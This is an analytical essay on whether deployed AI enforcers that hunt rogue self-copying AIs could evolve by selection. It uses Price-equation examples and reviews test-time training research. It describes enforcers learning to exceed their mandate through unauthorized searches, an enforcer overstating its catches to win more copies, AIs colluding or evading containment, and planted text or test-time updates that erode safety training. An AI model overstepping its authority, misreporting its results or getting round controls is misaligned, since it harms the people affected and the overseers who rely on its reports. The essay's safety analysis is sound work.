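# Continual learning, test-time training and natural selection among AI enforcers

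## Why might centrally trained AI enforcers escape natural selection?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that people deploy to detect, contain or outcompete other AI systems that copy themselves or act without authorization. The idea comes from a debate about whether AI systems could evolve by natural selection. Some researchers expect competition among AIs to favor those best at surviving and escaping human control. Skeptics reply that developers decide which AI systems to build and copy, which makes the systems more like livestock than wildlife. Enforcers don't fit neatly into either view, because a developer would make them and then release them to compete with AI systems that no developer controls. Whether they would stay as the developer made them depends partly on whether they keep learning after release, which is called continual learning. Test-time training is a form of continual learning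 in which a model changes while it works on a particular input.

In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry ended an argument against fears of AI domination by writing, "We'll need docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones." The terms come from animal breeding. *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*, calls a population domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and feral once it has regained that control.

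Boudry gave his reasons earlier in 2026, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He thinks it plausible that self-replicating agents will get loose at some point, by accident or through malice. He also accepts a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that incomplete containment will favor the AIs best able to get around it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe because defenders keep updating their tools. Docile AIs would join the defenders. Neither post describes how anyone would train such AIs, who would run them, or whether they would learn on the job. Learning on the job matters in an arms race because, if the hunted AIs keep changing, an enforcer that never changes will eventually stop catching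 them.

### Weights, checkpoints, copies and lineages

A neural network turns input into output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. To train the network, the developer gives it examples or tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

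Anyone who holds a checkpoint can load it onto a machine and start a copy, which is a running instance of the model. All copies from one checkpoint start with the same weights, but each receives its own inputs and builds up its own working state, such as the text of the task so far and the results of its searches. To act as an agent, a copy also needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model. A lineage consists of all the copies and later versions that descend from one checkpoint. If the developer trains an enforcer further and releases the result as version two, both versions and all their copies belong to the same lineage.

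Large language models have usually had frozen weights, meaning the weights do not change between a model's release and its replacement. The skeptical case about enforcers depends on this, often as an unstated assumption.

### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which refers to DNA or even to living things. Individuals in a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever affects those rates. If any one of these is missing, selection stops. In a herd of perfect clones, for example, some animals will have more calves than others, but every calf will be another copy of the same animal.

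Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development meets all three conditions. There will be many AI systems, and they will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Inheritance, which he calls retention, occurs whenever new systems copy, imitate or learn from old ones, or reuse their architecture and training data. No system has to reproduce itself, since the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of selection, requires only that successive versions be similar. Some systems will also spread further than others. The traits that help them spread may include accuracy and low cost, but also seeming useful or making operators reluctant to switch them off. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at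 others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions are met but dispute that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets the same conditions without producing selfish dogs.

Hendrycks has his own version of the enforcer, which he calls an AI Leviathan. It is a group of cooperating AIs that band together to stop defectors, modeled on the way human foraging bands gang up on would-be tyrants. He thinks it may be the best defense against individual selfish AIs, but he does not treat its members as exempt from evolution. He warns that they might collude against humans, and that one agent stronger than all the rest combined would make the arrangement useless. Keeping the group dependent on people would take artificial constraints, and he expects AIs to evolve ways around those eventually. Unlike a centrally trained force of enforcers, his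 Leviathan would be made up of AIs with differing goals. He argues elsewhere in the paper that variety in a population keeps one error from cascading through all of it. A force started from a single checkpoint lacks that protection, so a feral AI that learns to fool one copy has a good chance of fooling the others.

Hendrycks also included learning after release in his argument from the start. He says adaptive AIs can undergo thousands of changes an hour without supervision once released, and may pick up behaviors that nobody saw in testing. The work he cites on adaptiveness is a 2020 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues on test-time training, which is about keeping predictions accurate when inputs differ from the training data. It does not measure how often deployed agents change, so the figure is best read as an illustration of speed. A single copy that adjusts itself is learning, and its changes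 contribute to evolution only if they reach later copies and affect how many of them there are. The same condition applies to a scenario in Hendrycks's paper, which he labels speculative, where a single agent with slight selfish tendencies finds selfishness more useful as its power grows.

### The skeptical case in four premises

The skeptical case holds that centrally trained enforcers which do not reproduce themselves are not subject to natural selection. None of the skeptics sets it out as a list. Assembled from what they do say, it has four premises:

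1. Copies of an enforcer are identical.
2. What a copy learns in use dies with it.
3. People, not the copies, decide which models to copy.
4. People choose for docility.

These reasons amount to two separate arguments. The first is that the copies are identical and forget what they learn, which would rule out selection among them whatever people did, because there would be no variation to start with and no way to pass on any that arose. The second is that selection can happen, but human control and the preference for docility make it run in a safe direction. Boudry and Friederich rely almost entirely on the argument from human control. They mention sameness only in passing, as when they give most computer viruses as an example of things that replicate at different rates but have no source of mutation, or when they say that self-copying AIs would begin to evolve "if there also is a source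 of variation".

If developers let enforcers learn in the field, they directly weaken the argument that enforcers escape natural selection because they are all the same, but the argument from human control may still hold. The evidence for both arguments comes from work on dog breeds, computer viruses and chatbots, not on AI enforcers.

### What frozen weights support

If ten thousand copies start from one checkpoint and nothing alters their weights, the weights stay identical. Hendrycks himself cites Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation, so without variation in the weights, the weights would not adapt. Copying errors could introduce variation. Boudry and Friederich note that DNA copying makes roughly one error per 100,000 nucleotides before proofreading and repair, but they leave open whether mutations in AI would come from faulty copying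 or from designers. If an operator distributes an enforcer as a verified file, faulty copying seems a much smaller source of variation than designers' changes.

However, copies with identical weights may still behave differently. One copy might guard a bank's servers while another guards a hospital's, and one copy's harness might hold a memory file full of old cases while another's starts empty.

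Much the same is true of forgetting. Frozen weights don't change during use, so a copy started tomorrow from the same checkpoint will have nothing from today's hunt in its weights. But any notes that today's copy saved to a shared folder will remain, as will the logs if the developer keeps them for the next round of training.

Whether an enforcer's weights are frozen does not affect who copies it. The computer viruses in Boudry and Friederich's example spread without permission even though their code never changes, and an escaped enforcer with frozen weights could in principle spread the same way, by copying one file from machine to machine. A model that rewrote its weights every minute, on the other hand, might run in a data center where it had no means of copying anything.

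Freezing a model preserves whatever traits the developer chose, good or bad. Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". A weapon that a military has selected for lethality counts as domesticated in their sense, because humans control its reproduction. An enforcer's buyers would presumably want it to obey them and be relentless toward its targets, more like a guard dog than a spaniel. Whether training can keep those two traits separate is another problem, which freezing the model does not solve.

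### The premise at work

An argument in Boudry's July 2026 essay depends heavily on what happens after a model is released. He argues that a moth with deceptive markings has a stake in the deception, because the genes for the markings become more or less common depending on how well the markings work. He says a deployed language model has no such stake, since "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone".

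This is close to right for a single frozen copy. If it tricks an operator, its weights stay the same, and so do those of every other copy. But propagation depends on how many copies people start and which checkpoint they build on next. If an enforcer overstates its catches and the agency that runs it orders another thousand copies as a result, the deception has helped it propagate, in exactly Boudry's sense, even though its weights were frozen throughout. Hendrycks has this case in mind when he lists seeming useful among the traits that help an AI spread.

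People would have to notice it to prevent it. In his earlier post, Boudry says that AI laboratories respond to deceptive behavior by retraining against it in later releases, so deception appears to lower a model's fitness. This is hard to reconcile with the July claim. If developers breed out the deception they detect, then what goes into the next version does depend on how well the current one deceives. Boudry could reply, as he and Friederich argue in their joint paper, that the process would be Darwinian only if deceptiveness built up over many generations without ever provoking developers to select against it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this. That is a reasonable reply, but it relies on the vigilance of developers and no longer on the mere fact of deployment.

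Boudry supports his claim with a line from *The Resource Frame*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler that first appeared in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* and was substantially revised and retitled the following January. Drexler writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. An animal, he explains, lives or dies as a whole, so selection for survival has shaped everything about it. AI developers keep the parameters, or weights, that reduce errors on training tasks, the architectures that learn efficiently, and the procedures that reliably yield useful systems. None of these choices rewards a system for its own persistence. An AI also doesn't have to reproduce or repair itself as organisms do, because people can copy and update it from outside.

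This argument is about who selects and for what, so it does not need frozen weights, and Drexler does not assume them. In the same essay he describes "fleet learning", in which many deployed instances share updates to their weights based on what all of them have encountered. He thinks this poses no danger of survival drives, because knowledge and patterns of behavior carry over but no lasting individual exists to preserve. He may be right, but in such a fleet what a copy learns outlasts the copy, so the essay that Boudry quotes in support abandons one of the four premises.

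### Frozen between releases

Even if enforcers' weights stay frozen from release to replacement, they can change from one version to the next. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. They are right, but GPT-5 is still a different model, and people decided how it would differ. A line of enforcers would change in the same way each time the developer trained several candidates from the old version and released the one that did best. Those candidates vary, they inherit most of their weights from a common source, and only one of them goes on to have ten thousand copies. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold for versions, even while they fail for the weights of running copies. Boudry and Friederich would not object, since they count breeding as a process that satisfies the conditions. So a skeptic's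 claim that enforcers cannot evolve is justified only for the period between two releases.

The developer decides how long an enforcer stays frozen between releases, and the arms race with feral AIs pushes the developer to keep that time short. An enforcer replaced once a year spends nearly all its time frozen. One that receives new weights every night, in response to what the feral AIs did that day, is also frozen between releases, but its lineage has 365 chances a year to change.

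## What would count as selection among copies of one model?

A lineage of AI enforcers can change a great deal in a year without any selection among its copies. If the developer retrains the enforcer each evening and installs the new weights in every copy, all the copies change together, and none leaves more successors than another. To tell whether selection contributed to a change, we have to separate its effect from that of other causes. Biologists do this with an equation that George Price published in 1970.

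### The Price equation

*Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) is mainly about genes, but it gives one example that doesn't involve them. Suppose that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and that the course doesn't change anyone's IQ. Price's equation then gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enroll and the students who finish. The average rises only because of who drops out, and no reproduction is involved. Price (1995), published twenty years after his death, proposed a concept of selection meant to cover cases like this as well as genetic ones.

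In its usual modern form, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's numerical value for some trait and z̄ is the population average, so the left-hand side is the change in that average from one round to the next. Each individual leaves w successors, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and that of its successors. E is an average over all the parents, and Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together.

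The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes it as the change in the average that selection causes within a generation. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average difference between parents and their successors, weighted by how many successors each parent has. It includes any change to a trait between one copy and the next that comes from faulty copying, learning or retraining. Price could ignore this term in the simplest genetic case, where parents pass on their genes without bias, but with AI systems it can be larger than the selection term.

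The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot forecast on its own what a force of enforcers will do next year. A forecast would also require a model of how the enforcers learn and how their operators choose among them. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) discusses critics who compare the equation to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. The debate about enforcers is at a similar stage, since people disagree about whether enforcers could evolve but haven't settled what would count as evolving.

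### One hundred enforcers

In an invented example, an agency runs 100 copies of one enforcer, and z is the chance, per case, that a copy exceeds its mandate, for instance by searching a computer it has no authority to search. The copies have the same frozen weights and the same harness, so they all have the same z, 0.01. Some copies will close more cases than others because they guard busier networks, and the agency may start more new copies from those. The new copies will also have a z of 0.01, so the average z stays the same. As Gardner explains, Price showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line used to predict success from the trait. Here the variance of z is zero, so the selection term is zero however much the copies differ in success.

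Now the agency lets its enforcers learn on the job. Ninety stay at 0.01, while ten find that unauthorized searches help close cases and rise to 0.05. The average is now 0.014. The selection term is still zero because each copy has continued as itself, so all of the 0.004 increase comes from the transmission term.

At the end of the month, the agency replaces the force, starting new copies from each old one in proportion to the cases it closed. The ten riskier copies each closed 1.5 times as many cases as a cautious copy, so they leave 15 successors while the cautious copies leave 90. The average number of successors per copy, w̄, is 1.05, and the covariance between successors and overreach is 0.0018. Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives a selection term of about +0.0017. If every successor behaves exactly like its parent, the transmission term is zero and the new average overreach is 0.0157.

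That is a small change, but it compounds. The ratio of risky to cautious copies grows by half in every round, and after ten rounds the risky type makes up 86.5 percent of the force, with an average z of 0.0446. The average rises fastest in the sixth round, when the two types are about equally common and the variance is greatest. It can never exceed 0.05, because copying the riskiest enforcers spreads the overreach they have already learned without adding to it. The agency rewarded closed cases, and nobody there decided that enforcers should exceed their mandate more often.

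However, the equation gives the same result even if overreach does not affect how many cases a copy closes. Suppose the agency had posted the ten copies to busy networks, where they both closed more cases and picked up bad habits. The covariance would be the same, and the habit would spread just as much for as long as the agency kept copying from those posts. To find out whether overreach itself increases case counts, the agency would have to move copies between posts at random and see how their counts changed. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* credits Otsuka and Okasha with a causal interpretation of the equation, based on formal methods for working out what would have happened if some quantity had been different. With only 100 copies, luck can also affect the result, and Gardner removes it by using a parent's expected number of successors instead of its actual number.

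### Where the skeptic's premises fit

Each premise of the skeptical case concerns a different part of this calculation. If copies are identical, the variance is zero. If what a copy learns is lost when it is shut down, the transmission term cancels the effect of selection. The skeptical case also assumes that people decide which models to copy, which concerns who sets w, and that they choose for docility, which concerns the direction of the slope.

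Suppose the agency doesn't count cases closed by unauthorized searches, and audits its enforcers well enough that the risky copies end up with half as many successors as the cautious ones. After one round, the risky copies' share of the force falls from 10 percent to about 5, and the average z falls from 0.014 to 0.0121. Selection acts in the direction the agency wants, as in Boudry and Friederich's example of dog breeding.

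The arithmetic is the same whether a human, a program or a predator sets w. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that preference and choice play a key role in many cases called natural. Selection can therefore occur among enforcers even if people do the copying. A negative slope would be reassuring, and in the example the slope's sign depends on whether the agency's audits catch the unauthorized searches.

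Successors can also be harder to identify than in the example, where the agency replaces all the copies at once. An operator might shut down the copies with the worst records and start no new ones. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces, and he largely agrees with those who say such culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection. The speed of reproduction matters too. He imagines two types of organism that split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual has two offspring, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower one grows by only about 41 percent a day. Enforcers that finish and are relaunched early would have the same advantage, so an auditor should count successors over a fixed period, not per copy.

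### Resetting and averaging what the copies learned

In the ten-round calculation, every successor inherited exactly what its parent had learned. An agency could instead start all the successors from the original checkpoint, while still giving more successors to the copies that closed more cases. The selection term would remain +0.0017, but the successors of the risky copies would drop from 0.05 back to 0.01, making the transmission term −0.0057. The total change would be −0.004, which takes the average from 0.014 back to 0.01.

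It may seem odd to say selection acted when every successor is the same. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the equation whose covariance contains the successors' trait instead of the parents'. After a full reset the successors all have the same z, so in that version the selection term is zero and the loss of what the copies learned accounts for the entire −0.004. Both versions give the same total, but they differ in whether choosing among parents counts as selection when the choice doesn't affect the offspring's trait. Anyone who reports a figure for selection among enforcers should therefore say which version it comes from.

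A partial reset is harder to judge from outside. If retraining removes 30 percent of what the risky copies learned, their successors start at 0.038. These successors make up a larger share of their generation than the risky copies did of theirs, which exactly offsets the reduction and leaves the average at 0.014. Someone who tracked only the average would conclude that nothing was happening. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a population has variation, inheritance and differences in success but doesn't change. Richer individuals have more children and wealth runs in families, but some children end up poorer than their parents, by just enough to leave the population as it was.

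Learning can also affect selection when every copy is fully reset. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes "nonheritable learning", in which individuals learn during their lives but pass on only what they started with. In a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings, the target, succeeds. Individuals try random changes to their own string, and those that hit the target leave more copies of the string they were born with. Over generations, the inherited strings move closer to the target.

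Enforcers that all start from one checkpoint have no initial differences for this process to act on. But a developer might test five candidate checkpoints by letting copies of each learn in the field for a week, then wipe the copies and release whichever candidate's copies closed the most cases. If unauthorized searches help close cases, the winner could well be the checkpoint that learns to make them fastest. The released checkpoint would still be quick to learn overreach, even though everything its copies learned had been deleted.

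The agency could also average its copies into one new model and install that everywhere. Gardner's derivation assigns each successor exactly one parent, but the averaged model has a hundred. He handles sexual reproduction by counting gametes instead of children, and each copy's share in the average can similarly replace its number of successors. If the shares are equal, the selection term is zero and every copy ends up at 0.014, which means it exceeds its mandate 40 percent more often than the enforcer the developer originally released.

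If the agency gives a larger share to copies that closed more cases, every copy ends up at 0.0157. Frank describes heritable learning in much the same way, with a central process that collects what each unit has learned and weights each contribution by performance. One model replaced all the copies, so none had more successors than any other in the ordinary sense, but selection still came in through the size of their shares.

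| How the agency makes the next 100 copies | Selection term | Transmission term | New average z | Do the copies still differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each inherits what its parent learned | +0.0017 | 0 | 0.0157 | Yes |
| All start from the original checkpoint | +0.0017 | −0.0057 | 0.0100 | No |
| All get an equal average | 0 | 0 | 0.0140 | No |
| All get an average weighted by cases closed | +0.0017 | 0 | 0.0157 | No |

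The two averaging results assume that a model made by averaging weights behaves like the average of its parents, which is not always true. In a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, a copy with weights 1 and 4 multiplies its input by 4, and so does a copy with weights 4 and 1. Averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, so the merged copy multiplies its input by 6.25. The error is smaller when the copies have moved only slightly from a common checkpoint, but an agency would still need to test a merged enforcer to know its new z.

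### Variation, collective shift and selection

The example shows that deployed copies can learn without evolving. Once ten copies have reached 0.05, there is variation within the lineage. This is a problem for the people those ten copies search, but it doesn't affect any later copy if the agency wipes the ten. If the agency averages the copies equally, the lineage as a whole shifts from 0.01 to 0.014, but none of that shift comes from some copies outdoing others. Selection among copies accounts only for the further 0.0017 that appears when more successful copies contribute more to the next round.

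A collective shift can be larger than the effect of selection. Suppose that every night ten of the hundred copies learn enough to raise their z by 0.04, and the agency then merges all the copies, weighted by cases closed. The average rises by about 0.0057 a night, and 70 percent of that comes from the learning itself. Stopping selection by giving every copy equal weight would slow the drift but not end it. Ruling out natural selection therefore isn't enough to show that enforcers won't go bad.

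The distinction also clarifies claims from the wider debate. Hendrycks's figure of thousands of changes an hour is about how fast variation might arise. Drexler's fleet learning involves a collective shift, but it involves selection only if the more successful systems have more influence on the shared update.

Selection can occur between lineages even when there is none within them. Suppose an agency runs 100 frozen copies from each of two vendors. One vendor's enforcer has a z of 0.01, and the other's has a z of 0.05 and closes 1.5 times as many cases. The variance within each group is zero, but if the agency buys new copies in proportion to cases closed, the average z across both groups rises from 0.03 to 0.034 in one round. Frank shows that one can apply the Price equation to groups and then to the members of each group, so total selection is the sum of the two. In this example, all the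 selection is between vendors. Similarly, if a frozen enforcer wins extra orders by overstating its catches, its lineage grows relative to its rivals, but the mix of traits within that lineage stays the same.

### How much selection would matter?

Even when the selection term isn't zero, it may be too small to matter. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the Price equation to argue that microscopic machines that copied themselves exactly would hardly evolve at all. He stressed that the equation depends on covariance, so a strong correlation is not enough. If the ten risky enforcers had gone from 0.01 to only 0.0101, overreach would still be perfectly correlated with success, but one round of selection would raise the average by about 0.000004. Yudkowsky also listed conditions for selection to build complex adaptations, including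 substantial variation, accurate inheritance over many generations and frequent replacement of much of the population. He noted that a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread.

A commenter on the post objected that selection can do harm without building anything complex. They imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that controls when they stop. If a mutation disabled the circuit in one machine, a single step of selection would be enough for its descendants to overrun everything. The objection applies with some force to enforcers, because a tendency to exceed a mandate doesn't require anything complex, and ordinary learning could produce it in several copies at once. The number of generations required may not offer much protection either. An agency that replaced its copies every night would complete the example's ten rounds in ten days. If the risky copies had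 an advantage of 3 percent instead of 50, reaching the same 86.5 percent would take about 137 rounds, or four and a half months.

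## Does test-time training make running copies differ, and does the difference last?

Test-time training makes copies of one model differ because it changes each copy's weights while the copy works. In the example of the hundred enforcers, this is one way the ten copies could have picked up their bad habit. But most published methods discard the changed weights when the task ends, so the differences are lost unless an operator saves them.

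### How a copy changes while it works

Researchers have distinguished slow weights from fast weights since the 1980s. The developer trains the slow weights before release, and they then stay fixed. The fast weights start out the same in every copy but change with each input during use.

For each input, the model makes a prediction, measures how wrong it was, and adjusts its fast weights slightly to reduce the error:

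W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here x_t is the input, and W_(t−1) and W_t are the fast weights before and after the model learns from it. The loss, ℓ, measures the error. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The model then uses W_t to compute its output. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the model can train on the input itself, for instance by predicting each word from the ones before it.

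Suppose the rule updates a single fast weight W, and the model predicts a value v from a cue k by computing Wk. If the loss is ½(Wk − v)², the gradient is (Wk − v)k. Let W start at 0 and η be 0.5. One copy receives k = 1 and v = 2. It predicts 0, which is 2 too low, so W moves to 1. When the same pair arrives again, it predicts 1, and W moves to 1.5. A second copy receives k = 1 and v = −2 twice and ends up with W at −1.5. The two copies came from the same checkpoint but now give opposite answers to the same cue. W returns to 0 in both copies when their sessions end.

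This process has no randomness, so two copies that receive the same inputs in the same order stay identical. Any variation comes from differences in the inputs or their order. For example, a copy that receives (1, 2) and then (1, −2) finishes at −0.5, while a copy that receives the same two pairs in reverse finishes at 0.5. Two enforcers could therefore become different even if they had faced the same attacks in a different order.

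### Fast weights as a memory

Fast weights can help models handle long inputs. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a record of every token (a word or part of a word) it has read and consults the whole record for each new token, which gets slower as the input grows. Fast weights can instead hold a compressed version of the input in a fixed amount of space.

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built test-time training into layers of the network, each containing a small model that trains on the input as it arrives. The small model starts every input sequence with the same weights, which then change differently depending on the input. Their code creates a new small model for each sequence, so training on one text does not affect the weights that process the next. They tested networks with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights on inputs of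 up to 32,000 tokens. The networks' predictions kept improving as they read more, whereas those of Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, TTT-E2E, which updates part of the main network instead of adding small learners. It makes one update per batch of about 1,000 tokens, or 128 updates for a book-length input of 128,000 tokens. The updates change only one kind of layer, in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers sits beside one that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned before release. At 128,000 tokens, a model with three billion weights predicted text slightly better than a standard Transformer and processed it 2.7 times as fast. The updated weights return to their starting values when a new document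 begins.

The model was much worse than the standard Transformer at recalling details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model retrieved it 6 percent of the time and the Transformer 99 percent. Compression keeps general patterns but loses details, so an enforcer with this kind of memory could keep a habit of searching without authorization after losing any record of the case it learned the habit from. That would make the habit harder for an auditor to trace.

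TTT-E2E also trains on the model's own writing once there is enough of it to fill a batch. In a limited test, Tandon and colleagues let models continue a text for 8,000 tokens and found nothing wrong with the roughly 20 samples they inspected. An enforcer would write far more than 8,000 tokens in a month. It would also learn partly from its own past actions, so small early differences between copies might grow.

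Some designs let differences fade within a session. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, described a memory module that changes most when an input is surprising, as measured by the gradient. They let the effect of a surprise carry over to the next few inputs, reasoning that what follows is often worth remembering too. A forgetting gate also shrinks the old memory at each step, by an amount that depends on the input. If the gate removed 10 percent at every step and nothing new came in, a fast weight of 1.5 would fall to about 0.18 after 20 steps. The three Google researchers reported better results than Transformers and other fixed-memory designs, and said that Titans could handle inputs of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) gives reason for some caution about these claims, since it describes an attempt to rebuild the system that was difficult because the original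 paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Resetting is simple when there is one set of fast weights and the task has a clear end. It would be harder with Hope, a system that Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nested Learning*. Its fastest parts are designed to adapt and forget quickly, while slower parts hold more lasting knowledge. The researchers compare today's language models to patients who can't form new long-term memories, and they want future models to have no sharp division between training and use. A model like that has no natural moment for a reset. If an operator cleared only the fastest parts after each case, whatever had reached the slower ones would remain, and copies with different histories would still differ.

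### When is a memory a weight?

Whether a network's weights count as frozen can depend on how its computation is described. Sun and colleagues proved that one simple version of their method gives exactly the same output as linear attention, an existing method that uses earlier tokens with less computation than a Transformer's standard attention. Most people would say that a network with linear attention has frozen weights and a changing working state. When the same arithmetic is described as test-time training, that state is a set of fast weights that change with every token.

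In one sense, a simple form of test-time training has already reached large models. The example with a single fast weight follows the same rule as DeltaNet, an established design in the same family. Tandon and colleagues note that Gated DeltaNet, an extension of DeltaNet, has already been tested at large scale in a model called Kimi Linear. Commercial services, however, do not seem to openly retrain a model for each request. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) wrote in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that no provider offered a dedicated interface for this, so researchers used ordinary fine-tuning services. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes fixing a model's weights before deployment as the conventional approach.

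What happens at the end of a session matters more to the skeptical case than the name does. Frozen copies already differ in their working state, but test-time training lets a copy condense much more experience into a fixed amount of space. An operator could save the result as a file and load it into another copy.

### Learning by trial and error

The memory methods teach a model to predict what it reads. An enforcer would also need to get better at its job. Other methods have a model practice a task and learn from the results.

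A deployed model usually has no answer key to train on. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own most common answer instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and training makes the answers that match the most common one more likely. The researchers repeated this many times over a whole set of test questions. A math model with seven billion weights rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult high school competition, without the answer key. The same model fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

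Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one set of questions raised scores on others. To show this, they had to give the adapted model new questions, so its changes outlasted the task that produced them. These wider gains give an operator a reason to save the new weights. If learning to spot one feral AI helped an enforcer spot others, resetting its weights after each case would discard that improvement.

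Voting can also reinforce mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that happens to be popular earns the reward, becomes more common, and wins by more in the next round. Voting also introduces chance, which played no part in the example with one fast weight. Suppose identical copies each judge an unfamiliar program 64 times, with a 48 percent chance of calling it hostile each time, and then train on their own majority verdict. "Hostile" would win the first vote in about a third of the copies, and training would make that verdict more likely in those copies and less likely in most of the others. Copies that started out identical and examined the same program could end up disagreeing about it.

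TTT-Discover is a method for solving one hard problem at a time, using problems whose solutions a computer can score. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how the model behaves. A run consists of 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about $500. Training strongly favors the best attempts, and later attempts can build on earlier ones. The method set records on almost every problem they tried. For example, one of its programs for a graphics chip ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

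At the end of a run, TTT-Discover returns the best solution it found. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the trained model "merely a means" to that end, and note that it can do badly on average as long as it succeeds once. An adapter trained this way might therefore be a poor starting point for other work, and an operator would have less reason to save it than to save one trained by voting. But if a copy discovered a new way to detect a feral AI, the agency could still send the detection program to every other copy and delete the adapter. That would be inheritance outside the weights, which frozen enforcers can also have. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating an external memory can be an effective and cheaper alternative to updating weights.

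Newer systems split the learning among several models. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small planning model while the stronger model that carries out the plans stays frozen. If an agency built an enforcer this way, an inspector who checked only the stronger model's file would find it unchanged even if the enforcer's strategy had shifted. *MELD* (2026) presents a team of AI scientists that each update their own weights during a single project, along with a coordinator that learns how to organize them. This is closer to a force of enforcers that learn separately, and according to the paper, the team's organization and its members' behavior can "co-evolve". But the members adjust to one another by training toward a shared goal, which doesn't require any of them to leave more successors than the rest.

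### Do the updates weaken safety training?

Copies with different fast weights may not differ in any way that matters. The trait that mattered in the last section's example was a copy's chance of exceeding its mandate, and no developer of these methods set out to measure anything like that. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether chatbots still refuse harmful requests.

Antonelli and colleagues had several open models train briefly on each request before answering it, and counted the requests that drew at least one unsafe reply in ten tries. Training on the request alone raised the average from 4 to 17 percent. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, barely changed, and in some smaller ones the effect shrank with more training steps. When an attacker could choose what the model trained on, the average rose above 90 percent, and the larger models were vulnerable too. Antonelli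 and colleagues also cite Khattar and colleagues (2026), who found that hostile text fed to a model while it learned by voting amplified harmful behavior.

These results concern requests to a chatbot, so they don't show that an enforcer would start searching computers without permission. But enforcers would read a lot of material written by their opponents. A feral AI that knew its pursuer was learning from what it read could plant text meant to change the pursuer's behavior. In the tests, the damage lasted for only one reply, because the system then restored the original weights. If an enforcer kept its fast weights for a month, the damage could last that long too.

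### What would make the differences last?

The simplest way to preserve the differences is to let sessions run for a long time. Tandon and colleagues explain that most test-time training resets the model after each prediction because the test cases are unrelated. They cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a video stream of its workstation and improved much more without the reset. An enforcer guarding one network is more like the robot, since what it learned about the network yesterday is probably useful today. An operator who wanted good results would be tempted to leave it running.

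Long sessions allow selection even if no copy produces another. If ten sessions have a fast weight of 1.5 and ten have −1.5, the average is 0. If the operator then shuts down five of the −1.5 sessions because they perform worse, the average of the remaining fifteen is 0.5. Godfrey-Smith counts this kind of culling as only part of evolution by natural selection, and its effect disappears once all the sessions end.

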